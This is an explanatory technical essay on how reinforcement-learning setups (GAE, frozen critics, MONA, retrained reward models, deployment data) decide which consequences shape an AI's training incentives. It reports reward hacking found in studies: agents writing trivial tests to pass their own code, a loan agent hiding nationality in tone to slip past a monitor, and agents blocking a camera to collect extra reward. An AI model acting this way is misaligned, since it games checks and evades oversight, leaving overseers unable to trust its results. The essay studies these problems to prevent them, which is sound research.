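Critics usually keep learning during training, but some stay fixed. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes a method for training on human preferences in which developers first train a value model to predict how promising a partial answer is. They then freeze it and use it as the only critic, so outcomes during the run can't correct its forecasts.

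### Mixing forecasts with outcomes

Many systems combine the two methods. The software can add up the observed rewards for k steps and use the critic's forecast for everything after that. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, averages these estimates over every k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time. Schulman and colleagues show that the average simplifies to

wₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

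Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step method, and setting it to 1 gives the full return minus a baseline.

Suppose the only reward, R, comes 50 steps after an action, γ is 1 and λ is 0.95. Writing Vₗ for the critic's forecast l steps after the action, we can rearrange the sum:

wₜ = 0.05 · (V₁ + 0.95V₂ + 0.95²V₃ + … + 0.95⁴⁹V₅₀) + 0.95⁵⁰ · R − V₀

The factor on R is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so the outcome keeps about 8 percent of its direct effect, and the forecasts along the way make up the other 92 percent.

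In the coding example, if the critic's value stays at 8 until the end, the weight on the edit is +4.15 if the build succeeds and +3.38 if it fails. Now suppose a crash at step 10 makes the build certain to fail, and the critic's value drops to 0 from that step on. The weight on the edit falls to −1.04. Failure therefore lowers the weight by 0.77 if the critic doesn't predict it before the last step, but by about 5.2 if the critic predicts it from step 10. The crash changes the credit assigned to the edit much more than the failed build does.

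A discount can produce the same 8 percent with a different effect on what training reinforces. With γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, the factor on a reward 50 steps away is 0.95⁵⁰, and the reward counts for only about 8 percent of its value in training because no forecast supplies the rest. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an accurate critic's predictions supply the remaining 92 percent, so the reward counts in full. S for the final reward alone is the same under both settings. Schulman and colleagues note that lowering γ biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, whereas lowering λ does so only if the critic is inaccurate.

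For language models, the steps are usually tokens, and there can be thousands of them. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a hard mathematics competition. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), a study of long written reasoning, uses 0.95 as the default λ for PPO. At that value, a token 1,000 steps before the end directly receives 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ of the final reward, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. If the software stores seven significant digits, rounding removes the final reward from an ordinary-sized weight for any token more than about 315 steps before the end. Under the strict test, training would then give the model no incentive to begin its reasoning in a way that leads to the right answer.

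Developers also change λ for reasons unrelated to how far ahead they want the model to plan. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes how the method *VAPO* (2025) adjusts λ to the length of the response so that the reward signal doesn't fade too much in long ones. If a strict test ignores effects below some threshold, the same final grade could be within-episode for the first word of one answer and beyond-episode for the first word of another.

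### MONA: blocking outcomes on purpose

Temporal-difference methods use forecasts to approximate the long-run return with less noise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use them to stop training from responding to later outcomes. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a response to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. They are most concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Under MONA, the weight on an action includes only

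r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can think far ahead, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues use the same theory of incentives as the nested-counterfactual version of the gradient test. They prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the state and rewards at that step but not at any later step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The approval is one of the rewards at that step, so the agent can still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

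"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not coverage, and this score counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests are equally correct and earn 0.09 each, and the code then passes half of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training without a baseline, the weight on writing the tests is 0.59 if they are thorough and 1.09 if they are trivial. Under MONA it is 0.09 either way. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests. It earned more measured reward than MONA but did worse on held-out, high-quality tests.

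In the second environment, a model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from its own rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. By construction, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in its tone. When an English and a Welsh applicant had the same finances, it described the English applicant's prospects more doubtfully and then rejected that applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality label, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without knowing nationality.

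The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the original team's released PPO results, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of runs and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and did the intended task in 99.9 percent of runs.

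Those MONA results used an ideal approval signal computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behavior. The best run again had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. This is little evidence either way on whether learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath also used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly a single random seed.

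### Forecasts that let the outcome back in

MONA's protection against reward hacking depends on how the overseer produces the approval. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed the rewritten loan application to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the result of its decision as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but reward hacking returned because the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the signal.

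The gradient test correctly counts the decision as within-episode, because the summary affects the frozen model's decision, which sets the approval before the update. A forecaster with fixed parameters can therefore still extend the episode if it forecasts by simulating what happens next. Similarly, *RLHS* (2025) shows raters simulated future outcomes of a model's advice, so those outcomes are within-episode, while the user's real outcome is not. This method improved on immediate feedback in three consultancy tasks.

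Other forecasts restore the incentive without the test detecting it. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who uses a prediction market to set the approval. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid the price up. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack. The loan decision has not happened, so it remains beyond-episode under the strict test, yet training again favors a summary that prepares for it.

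Carlsmith's concession has a formal version in the limiting case where the forecast is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the whole task, even though its episode is one step long. That policy is optimal for the measured reward, which in Camera Dropbox is highest when the agent blocks the camera. Training on a perfect forecast of that reward would therefore teach the agent to block the camera.

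Suppose an agent has just blocked the camera, and a frozen critic has already learned that this leads to two rewards instead of one. Ignoring the small penalty per step, the critic's value rises from 1 to 2, so blocking gets a one-step weight of +1. An overseer who wants one box in the hole would give blocking no approval. Neither weight depends on the boxes the agent later pushes in, so the strict test gives both methods a one-step episode, even though the critic's forecast trains the agent to hack and the overseer's approval does not.

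### Whether forecasts should count

A commenter on Carlsmith's post objected to this kind of result: "What matters is the robustness of correlations, not directness." On this view, it doesn't matter whether a gradient responds to the coins or to a reliable sign of the coins. We could build this into the test by comparing the average weight on actions that lead to C with the average weight on similar actions that don't. In the Camera Dropbox example, the second reward would then count for the critic and not for the overseer. The test would also give the same answer for one-step and full-return training whenever the critic is accurate.

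But ratings can correlate with outcomes much further away than any the rater forecasts. If a rater prefers tidy code, and tidy code tends to have fewer bugs ten years later, those bugs would be within the episode even if the rater never thought about them. As with backtracking, the end of the training run would no longer limit the episode's length. Restricting the test to the consequences being forecast would help with a critic, which predicts a defined quantity. It would help less with a human rater asked whether a decision is good for the company, since the rater may be thinking of next month, next decade or no particular date.

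Excluding forecasts also separates two kinds of pressure that respond differently to deception. Suppose an agent writes code that must still work in a year, and a reviewer rates it today. The reviewer flags 70 percent of faulty programs and 10 percent of sound ones, and the weight is 1 if a program isn't flagged and 0 if it is. Sound code averages 0.9 and faulty code 0.3, so training favors sound code by 0.6. If the developer instead waited a year and rewarded the result, the difference would be 1. If the agent then learns to write faulty code that looks as good as sound code, the reviewer flags only 10 percent of it, and the difference in average weight falls from 0.6 to 0. The difference would still be 1 if the developer waited for the result.

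A forecast creates pressure toward a distant outcome only while the forecaster can tell which actions lead to it. The pressure can be close to that of a long episode early in training and then disappear as the model improves, even if the training code stays the same. Using the actual outcome avoids this weakness, but an agent that can tamper with the measurement may exploit the longer episode in other ways, as in Camera Dropbox. Farquhar and colleagues accept the weakness of forecasts in exchange for removing incentives to set up later hacks. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, partly because it gives up effective strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance.

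Whether predicted outcomes count as part of the episode matters most for developers who want long-horizon behavior but can't wait for long-horizon results. Suppose, as in Carlsmith's profit example, that a company rates an agent's work each evening by how much it expects the work to add to profits over the next year. If predicted outcomes don't count, the episode lasts about a day, and an agent that wants high profits next year has the kind of beyond-episode goal that scheming requires. If they do count, the episode lasts about a year, and the same agent, with the same parameters and behavior, has a goal that falls within the episode.

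Carlsmith treats this as a separate case from training on long episodes. If an episode lasts a month because the software waits a month for results, training still works against goals that reach beyond the month. The evening ratings, by contrast, may go up when a model gives up profit today for more profit next year. Carlsmith thinks both approaches make the goals that motivate scheming more likely. Whether rewarding apparent concern for the long term produces real concern depends on how models generalize.

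For a training run with forecasts, it is more useful to record two horizons than one. The first is how far ahead actual outcomes can change the weight, and the second is how far ahead the forecaster tries to look. For the evening ratings, these are a day and a year. The second needs evidence. Zhang classifies critics and AI judges as predictive proxies unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when a run continues. The company could let a random sample of projects run for the full year and compare the results with the original ratings. It could repeat the check as the agent changes, because ratings that predicted profit for last year's agent may not do so for one that has learned what the raters like.

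## When the critic or reward model is retrained during the run

Developers often retrain a reward model or critic on the policy's latest outputs, because a scorer that worked well for an earlier policy may not work for the current one. If raters label a transcript and developers use the label to retrain the reward model, the change in the reward model is partly a consequence of what the policy wrote. That consequence is within-episode only if the software sets the transcript's weight after the reward model changes.

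### The order of events in one loop

A simple training loop has six steps:

1. The policy produces rollouts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The software updates the policy.
4. Raters label some of the rollouts.
5. Developers retrain the reward model on the labels.
6. The updated policy produces the next rollouts.

The software has finished with the first rollouts by the end of step 3, so steps 4 to 6 cannot change the gradient for their actions. If a developer moved steps 4 and 5 ahead of step 3 and rescored the rollouts, the labels could change that gradient.

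Some loops use separate responses for labeling and for training the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a labeler picks the better one. The developers train a new reward model on these choices, freeze it, and use PPO to train the policy on a different set of instructions. No response gets both a label and a policy gradient, so an action's influence on the reward model is always beyond-episode in this setup.

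### A transcript that the software uses twice

Suppose the first reward model scores a coding agent's transcript at 0.6 and the baseline is 0.5, so the weight on the agent's actions is +0.1. Raters then approve of the transcript, and the retrained reward model would score it at 0.9. If they had disapproved, the retrained model would have scored it at 0.3.

| When the software sets the weight | Raters approve | Raters disapprove | S for approval |
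|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| After retraining | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

If the software uses the transcript once and discards it, the retraining is beyond-episode. If it stores the transcript, rescores it and trains on it again, the same retraining is within-episode for the second update. We can give a separate answer for each update. Rege similarly treats the same content at two points in training as two occurrences, because the learner has changed in between. As Zhang points out, different verifiers define different quantities, so +0.1 and +0.4 are not two estimates of the same credit.

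Rescoring also makes the weight depend on whatever influenced the labels. If a user reports a bug two days after the agent finishes, and the raters read the report before labeling the transcript, the report can change the second weight but not the first. Storing the transcript therefore extends the episode by at least two days.

This example assumes that the reward model learns a lot from one label, but other labels usually cause most of the change. Suppose the retrained model would have given the transcript 0.88 even without training on that transcript's label. The agent's influence on the reward model then adds only 0.02 to the second weight. The rest of the increase comes from changes that this transcript didn't cause.

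### Rescoring a replay buffer

Early work on learning from human feedback mostly avoided reusing old rollouts. According to *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model in 2017 while the agent was still learning. They chose algorithms that learn from fresh rollouts because these cope better with a changing reward, but such algorithms need a lot of experience.

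PEBBLE instead keeps past situations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer, which the agent can train on repeatedly. After each round of feedback, it retrains the reward model and relabels every reward in the buffer. Lee and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, with a scripted teacher that compared clips of behavior. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Relabeling significantly improved performance in the one task where they tested it separately. *PRIMT* (2025) still uses the same relabeling. Relabeling is meant to stabilize learning from old data, but it also lets later feedback change how the agent learns from old actions.

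How to apply the gradient test is less clear here, because PEBBLE's learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, doesn't apply a policy gradient to stored actions. It trains a critic on the stored actions and rewards. To update the policy, it samples a new action from the current policy in a stored situation and moves the policy toward actions to which the critic assigns high values. If we looked only for a gradient on the original action, we would find none, and even the action's immediate reward would count as beyond-episode. We should instead ask whether a consequence would change the gradient for the same action if the policy produced it again in that situation. The relabeled reward can do this by changing the value the critic assigns to the action. This test is still narrower than one about kinds of action, because it concerns one action in one situation.

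### Refitting a critic between passes

Refitting a critic can also bring an outcome into the episode. In the earlier coding example, an edit raised the critic's forecast from 4 to 8, so its one-step weight was +4 whether or not the project later built. Suppose the software stores this rollout and then moves the post-edit forecast a quarter of the way toward the observed reward, which is 10 for a successful build and 0 for a failed one. The forecast becomes 8.5 after a success or 6 after a failure. If the pre-edit forecast stays at 4, the edit's weight on a second pass is +4.5 after a success or +2 after a failure.

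S for a success instead of a failure is +2.5 on the second pass, a quarter of its value with the full observed return. So a one-step method doesn't guarantee a one-step episode if the critic learns between passes.

The number of passes can matter too. Many critics learn from their own forecast for the next state instead of from the final result. If such a critic stores a separate value for each state and updates them all at once, the effect of the final result moves back one step per pass, so it takes about 50 passes to reach a state 50 steps before the end. A neural network might need fewer passes, because changing its forecast for one state also changes its forecasts for similar states.

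When the critic supplies only a baseline, refitting it on the same rollout has a different effect. If V is the old baseline, R is the return and the critic moves a fraction η toward R, the new weight is

R − [V + η(R − V)] = (1 − η)(R − V)

With V = 4 and η = 0.25, the weight changes from +6 to +4.5 after a success and from −4 to −3 after a failure. The new baseline depends on the action's outcome, so the usual proof that baselines cancel doesn't apply. In this simple case, though, refitting only shrinks the update. Refitting has no effect if the software computes all the advantages before the first pass and keeps them for later passes.

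### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, some machines generate rollouts while others update the policy, so a finished rollout may wait in a queue. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers can run the main steps of RLHF together, but often run them one after another for language models.

If the software scores each transcript when it finishes and keeps that score, changes to the reward model during the wait don't affect the weight. If it scores transcripts just before the update, they can. Suppose that retraining on a transcript's own label would raise its score from 0.6 to 0.9, but only 10 percent of transcripts wait long enough for this to happen. With a baseline of 0.5, the expected weight is

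0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13

Without the retraining, it would be 0.1, so S is +0.03. As with random grading, we should average over the length of the wait if the agent can't affect it. But if the software processes short transcripts first, an agent can make its transcript wait longer by writing more, so the wait is a consequence of the agent's action.

### How the new scorer affects later actions

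Retraining the reward model can also affect the policy through the policy's later actions, even if the software never reuses the first transcript. Suppose the policy writes half its summaries in a confident style and half in a cautious one. The first reward model gives both styles 0.6, so training favors neither. Raters prefer the confident summaries, so the retrained reward model gives them 0.9 and still gives cautious ones 0.6. If p is the probability of a confident summary, the average push toward confidence in the next round is p(1 − p) × 0.3, or 0.075 at p = 0.5.

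The first confident summaries helped create this push, but their own gradients didn't reflect it. The single-action test leaves out this effect. In Carlsmith's daily dilemma, yesterday's gift cancels out because it raises the reward for giving and taking equally, but here the earlier actions change the difference between the rewards for the two options.

Training reinforces a behavior through this route only when the behavior shifts the scorer toward favoring it, whether or not the model intends that. If confident summaries led raters to be more generous to every summary, the extra reward would cancel out. If they led raters to prefer cautious summaries, training would make confident ones rarer.

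Timing matters when such a behavior earns a lower reward at first. Suppose a new style scores 0.5 while the usual style scores 0.6, but raters who saw the new style would give it 0.9. Training discourages the new style until the reward model is retrained on the raters' labels. After enough updates, the policy may have stopped using the style, so raters have no examples of it to label. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this problem more generally. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, while underrated ones disappear, and errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

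An action can also affect later updates by lowering a critic's expectations. Suppose an agent chooses between working, which earns 10, and idling, which earns 0, each with probability 0.5. The critic expects 5. After the agent idles once, the critic's forecast moves a quarter of the way toward 0, to 3.75:

| Critic's forecast | Weight on working | Weight on idling | Average push toward working |
|---|---|---|---|
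| 5 | +5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 3.75 | +6.25 | −3.75 | 2.5 |

The next success gets a larger advantage, but the average update doesn't change, because the baseline falls by the same amount for both actions. The idle rollout received a weight of −5 and gets no credit for the later success. Training therefore doesn't teach the agent to perform badly now to beat the baseline later.

The result is different if the software uses the critic's forecasts in place of outcomes. Suppose one action causes the critic's forecast for a state to drop from 8 to 6. With no discount, later actions that enter the state get 2 less credit under the one-step method, and actions taken from it get 2 more. These changes cancel in the total for a rollout, but they affect different actions, so the agent can become less likely to enter the state even though the environment has not changed.

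### Evidence from repeated retraining

Wolf and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues (2022) with the first use of iterated RLHF for language models. To study whether it reduces overoptimization, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model, they ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human labelers. With only one round, this model's scores became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. With repeated retraining, they stayed positive in comparisons that restarted the policy each round. Gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

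These experiments compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Using all the labels also means a response from round 1 can still directly influence the reward model in round 4.

The most robust setup also restarted the policy from the same checkpoint in every round, so what the policy learned in one round could affect the next only through the labels on its responses. A policy that had learned to influence raters would have to learn this again after each restart. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, with the reward model trained on samples from all rounds, the policy overoptimized in the second round and didn't recover. Its average score from the labeler stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

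This is fairly good evidence that new labels can correct a reward model, at least in small models with a consistent labeler. It doesn't show what happens when a policy can change what human raters prefer, because the simulated labeler stayed the same throughout.

Some systems retrain the scorer without new human labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains a reward model on samples from the policy to keep it accurate on the policy's current outputs. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and the reward model. In its experiments, mixing labels from the original reward model with comparisons that track changes in the policy worked better than either alone. Without people to check the new data, the policy's outputs can affect the scorer more directly.

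In *RLAnything* (2026), the policy and a judge of individual steps learn from the same rollouts. The judge's reward for each evaluation is

overall quality signal for the step × judge's label

The quality signal ranges from −1 to 1. If it is 0.8, the judge receives a reward of 0.8 for a label of +1 and −0.8 for a label of −1. The policy's actions therefore affect how the judge learns to evaluate later steps.

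### Rewarding influence on the next scorer

*SAIL* (2024) notes that most online RLHF methods ignore how the policy's responses affect what the reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate what a policy gradient leaves out as a result. They model training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to the policy's outputs. A policy that took this into account would maximize

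r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here r is the current reward for response y to prompt x. I is the change in the reward model's parameters from giving this response slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction in which changing those parameters would most raise the policy's average reward. The angle brackets measure how closely I and g align. Ordinary policy gradients include r but omit the second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering. Omitting it agrees with the gradient test's answer for a transcript that the software uses once.

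One might expect the missing term to encourage manipulation, but with accurate labels it can do the opposite. For a reward model that learns from numerical ratings, a simplified version of the term is

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

where U is the response's true value and ‖∇r‖² measures how much training on the response would change its score. If the reward model gives 0.9 to a response worth 0.3, new labels will lower the score, so the term is negative. If it gives 0.3 to a response worth 0.9, the term is positive. A policy that looks ahead would therefore avoid exploiting errors that retraining is about to correct.

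In practice, the reward model learns from the rater's label, which may differ from U. If a response is worth 0.3 but persuades the rater to give it 0.9, the formula should use 0.9 in place of U. If the current score is 0.6, the difference becomes +0.3 instead of −0.3. Whether it is safe to reward this influence depends on whether the policy can mislead the people who correct the reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective. In a small simulation with 4,000 rounds, ordinary training first moved toward the best action and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. This version of FPO had access to the true value of each action. In further tests, ordinary training was especially likely to fail when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values.

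They also trained a language model with a billion parameters for 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight responses and was trained on the one with the highest score. One version of FPO estimated its correction from the difference between successive reward models. On 817 test questions, an AI judge preferred this version's answers 242 times and the ordinary model's 201 times, with 374 ties. A second version did better, with 440 wins, 256 losses and 121 ties against the ordinary model. But it used the simulated labeler when choosing among the eight responses, so some of its advantage may have come from better information about quality.

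Even with FPO, the actual retraining of the reward model after an update is beyond-episode for the responses in that update. The correction is a forecast, like the approval in MONA, because the software computes it before the retraining happens. The correction can still make training favor responses that are likely to change the reward model in a useful direction.

These experiments add the missing term by hand. No study seems to have measured whether a policy learns to influence its future scorer when developers retrain that scorer in an ordinary RLHF loop. Gauthier and colleagues show that ordinary updates omit the incentive, but their result doesn't rule out the second route or a model that deliberately influences its scorer because of goals it learned some other way.

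The nearest experimental evidence comes from agents that learn their reward function during an episode. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which the agent is a child who can ask a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to become a banker without asking. With no answer, it gave each career equal probability of being the right one, so it counted half of the 10. After a step penalty of 0.1, its reward was 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the parents' standard. Whether the agent asked affected its reward for that same episode, so the result supports the within-episode case. It doesn't show whether an agent would do the same when the scorer changes only after the update.

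### Training on deployment data

When developers train on records of a deployed model's work, an action may come months before the update based on it. Suppose a company stores conversations from January 1 to March 31 and trains on them on April 15. The consequences of a January 1 conversation could affect its gradient for 104 days, while those of a March 31 conversation could do so for 15.

These are upper limits. If the weight comes from a rating the user gave at the end of the conversation and nobody can edit, the episode ends with that rating. If raters review the conversations in April and can see whether customers later returned or complained, those events are part of the episode whenever they affect the score. The company might also label some January conversations in February, retrain its reward model in March and use the new model to score all the stored conversations. A January answer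 could then affect its own gradient by changing the reward model, as in the example where the score rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

Training may update a newer model than the one that wrote the answer. We can still apply the gradient test, because the software computes how to make the newer model more or less likely to give that answer. Later consequences can change this gradient even if the company has stopped using the older model.

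If a company keeps training its model throughout deployment, there is no final training date to limit how long episodes can be. The limit for each action is then the last time the software trains on the record of that action. If the company deleted every record after 90 days, including any copies it might train on, the limit would be at most 90 days after the action. Otherwise, a developer would need to log when each action happened, when the software last set that action's weight, and which version of the scorer it used.

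## Checking the test against what learners do

If the gradient test describes incentives correctly, a learner should not give up reward now for reward that the test places beyond the episode. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike checked this in 2020 with a small environment based on the prisoner's dilemma. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one, which it cannot see:

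| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last step | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defected last step | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount to 0, so the weight on each action included only that step's reward. The episode is therefore one step long under the gradient test, and training should teach the agent to defect.

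REINFORCE did teach the agent to defect. The policy had one adjustable parameter, and without an additional layer of training the agent almost never learned to cooperate. If p is the probability of defecting, the average push toward defecting is p(1 − p) × 0.5, whatever the agent did at the previous step.

A second task tested ordinary gradient descent on predictions. The learner predicted two random quantities that both averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step, but added at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error. The learner's predictions stayed near zero, so gradient descent passed this test too.

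Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" if the learner would respond to it more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. A learner can ignore a revealed incentive because the task is too hard or the training too short, so Krueger and colleagues kept the environments tiny to make these explanations unlikely. Q-learning and population-based training sometimes produced cooperation in the dilemma, even though the basic learner tried to maximize only each step's reward.

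### How Q-learning can learn to cooperate

Q-learning stores an estimated value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In this experiment, each estimate was the average immediate reward that had followed the action so far, and the agent chose a random action 10 percent of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. Carlsmith reprints plots of five runs, in which three agents learn to defect and two cooperate almost 90 percent of the time. The runs lasted 3,000 steps, and cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

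The result depended on an unusual kind of start, without which the agent always learned to defect. The researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting and receiving −0.5, and set the previous action to "cooperate". Cooperating on the first step then earned 0, so cooperation looked better from the beginning.

Carlsmith's daily dilemma, in which an agent takes 1 unit or gives 10 to the next day's agent, makes the mechanism easier to see. The average rewards are:

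after giving: 10 × P(yesterday's agent gave | today's agent gives)

after taking: 1 + 10 × P(yesterday's agent gave | today's agent takes)

Giving has the higher average if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.1. If the agent follows a fixed policy and draws each day's action independently, the two probabilities are equal and taking is ahead by 1. But a learning agent changes its policy, and its averages still include rewards from earlier policies. Suppose it gives 95 percent of the time for 100 days and then 5 percent of the time for another 100. Ignoring the first day of each period, the averages are:

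| | After giving | After taking |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 days | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Next 100 days | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All 200 days | 9.05 | 1.95 |

Taking yields 1 more than giving in each period, but giving has a much higher overall average because most gifts came in the period when most days were good. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A learner that compares the overall averages will choose to give.

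With Krueger and colleagues' payoffs, the required gap is 0.5 instead of 0.1. In the runs that cooperated, the estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07. Given the payoffs, these estimates imply that the agent had cooperated on the previous step in about 93 percent of the cases where it cooperated and 43 percent of the cases where it defected. That is the required gap of 0.5, at which the two actions look equally good. The two percentages also imply that the agent cooperated about 86 percent of the time, which fits the 80 to 90 percent in the plots.

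The estimates can stay balanced because each choice changes them. An agent that has been cooperating occasionally defects at random and earns +0.5, which raises its estimate for defecting. If that estimate becomes the higher one, the agent starts defecting repeatedly and earns −0.5 each time. The estimate for defecting then falls, while the estimate for cooperating, which the agent now rarely updates, barely changes. Eventually the agent returns to cooperating.

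The gradient test for single actions misses this effect. No update credits Monday's gift with the reward it brings on Tuesday, but if the agent gives again on Tuesday, that reward raises its estimate of the value of giving. The test gives the correct episode length for each action, one day, but that doesn't mean this learner will ignore the next day.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a similar cycle, which they call spontaneous coupling, when two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. The learners explore independently, but each one's reward depends on both actions, so their estimates become correlated and they tend to cooperate and defect together. They trace the problem to unequal learning rates. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it took, so the estimate for a rarely chosen action can stay out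 of date for a long time. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms that update every action's estimate at the same speed avoid these cycles and learn to play only undominated strategies, which in this game means defecting.

More exploration can also prevent the cycle. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a payoff-dependent threshold above which random exploration eliminates spontaneous coupling. This suggests that a developer could change whether a Q-learner gives up current reward for later reward by changing its exploration rate, without changing the time horizon of its updates.

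Cooperation by this route is unlikely to become complete. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in environments whose rewards depend on the agent's policy, learners based on action values can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best to an agent that follows it. Always giving is not ratifiable, because an agent that always gives receives 10 each day and would receive 11 if it took. This fits the experiment, where the cooperating agents kept defecting some of the time.

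*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners can learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov even if both begin by always defecting. Pavlov responds to the previous round, but Krueger and colleagues' agent could not see its previous action, so the proof doesn't show that their result would occur without the special start.

### Carlsmith's puzzle about lucky episodes

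Carlsmith wondered whether good days could also reinforce giving under policy gradients. He noted that these algorithms resemble causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, but he wasn't sure the resemblance would hold in this case.

The test matches what an ordinary policy gradient does, because yesterday's gift cancels out of the average update. This assumes that today's action is independent of whether yesterday's agent gave, given the current parameters and everything the agent can observe. That holds when the software trains on fresh rollouts, because yesterday's choice can influence today's only through the parameters and observations, and both are fixed before the agent samples its action. If the agent learns from a note whether yesterday's agent gave, good and bad days become different situations, but taking still has a weight 1 larger than giving in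 each.

The assumption can fail when the software mixes data from different versions of the policy. Suppose it stores the 200 days in the earlier table and uses them all for one update, with the average reward of 5.5 as the baseline. The average weight is +3.55 on giving and −3.55 on taking. If the software treats the data as though the current policy had produced it, the average push is about +1.78 toward giving regardless of the current probability of giving, so the old data produces the Q-learning effect in a policy gradient.

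Developers can remove this effect by multiplying each contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent chose it. If the current policy gives half the time, a gift from the first period counts 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 times, while a rare gift from the second period counts 0.5/0.05 = 10 times. The average push becomes −0.25, the same as with fresh data. PPO's probability ratio makes this kind of correction, but clipping limits it. A developer who trains on old rollouts therefore needs to know which policy's probabilities the software recorded and whether it uses them.

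### Selection among learners

Population-based training (PBT) adds another layer of selection. It trains many learners in parallel and periodically compares their performance. In the version Krueger and colleagues used, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, then randomly adjusts the learning rates. The copies include everything the learners have learned as well as their settings.

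Each learner in the dilemma used the same REINFORCE algorithm that had learned to defect without PBT. PBT compared learners only by their reward on the last step before each selection, yet large populations with frequent selection often learned to cooperate. Each learner stayed in its own copy of the environment, so one that had been cooperating was likely to earn a high reward on that last step. Selection could then favor its parameters even though no gradient had credited its earlier cooperation.

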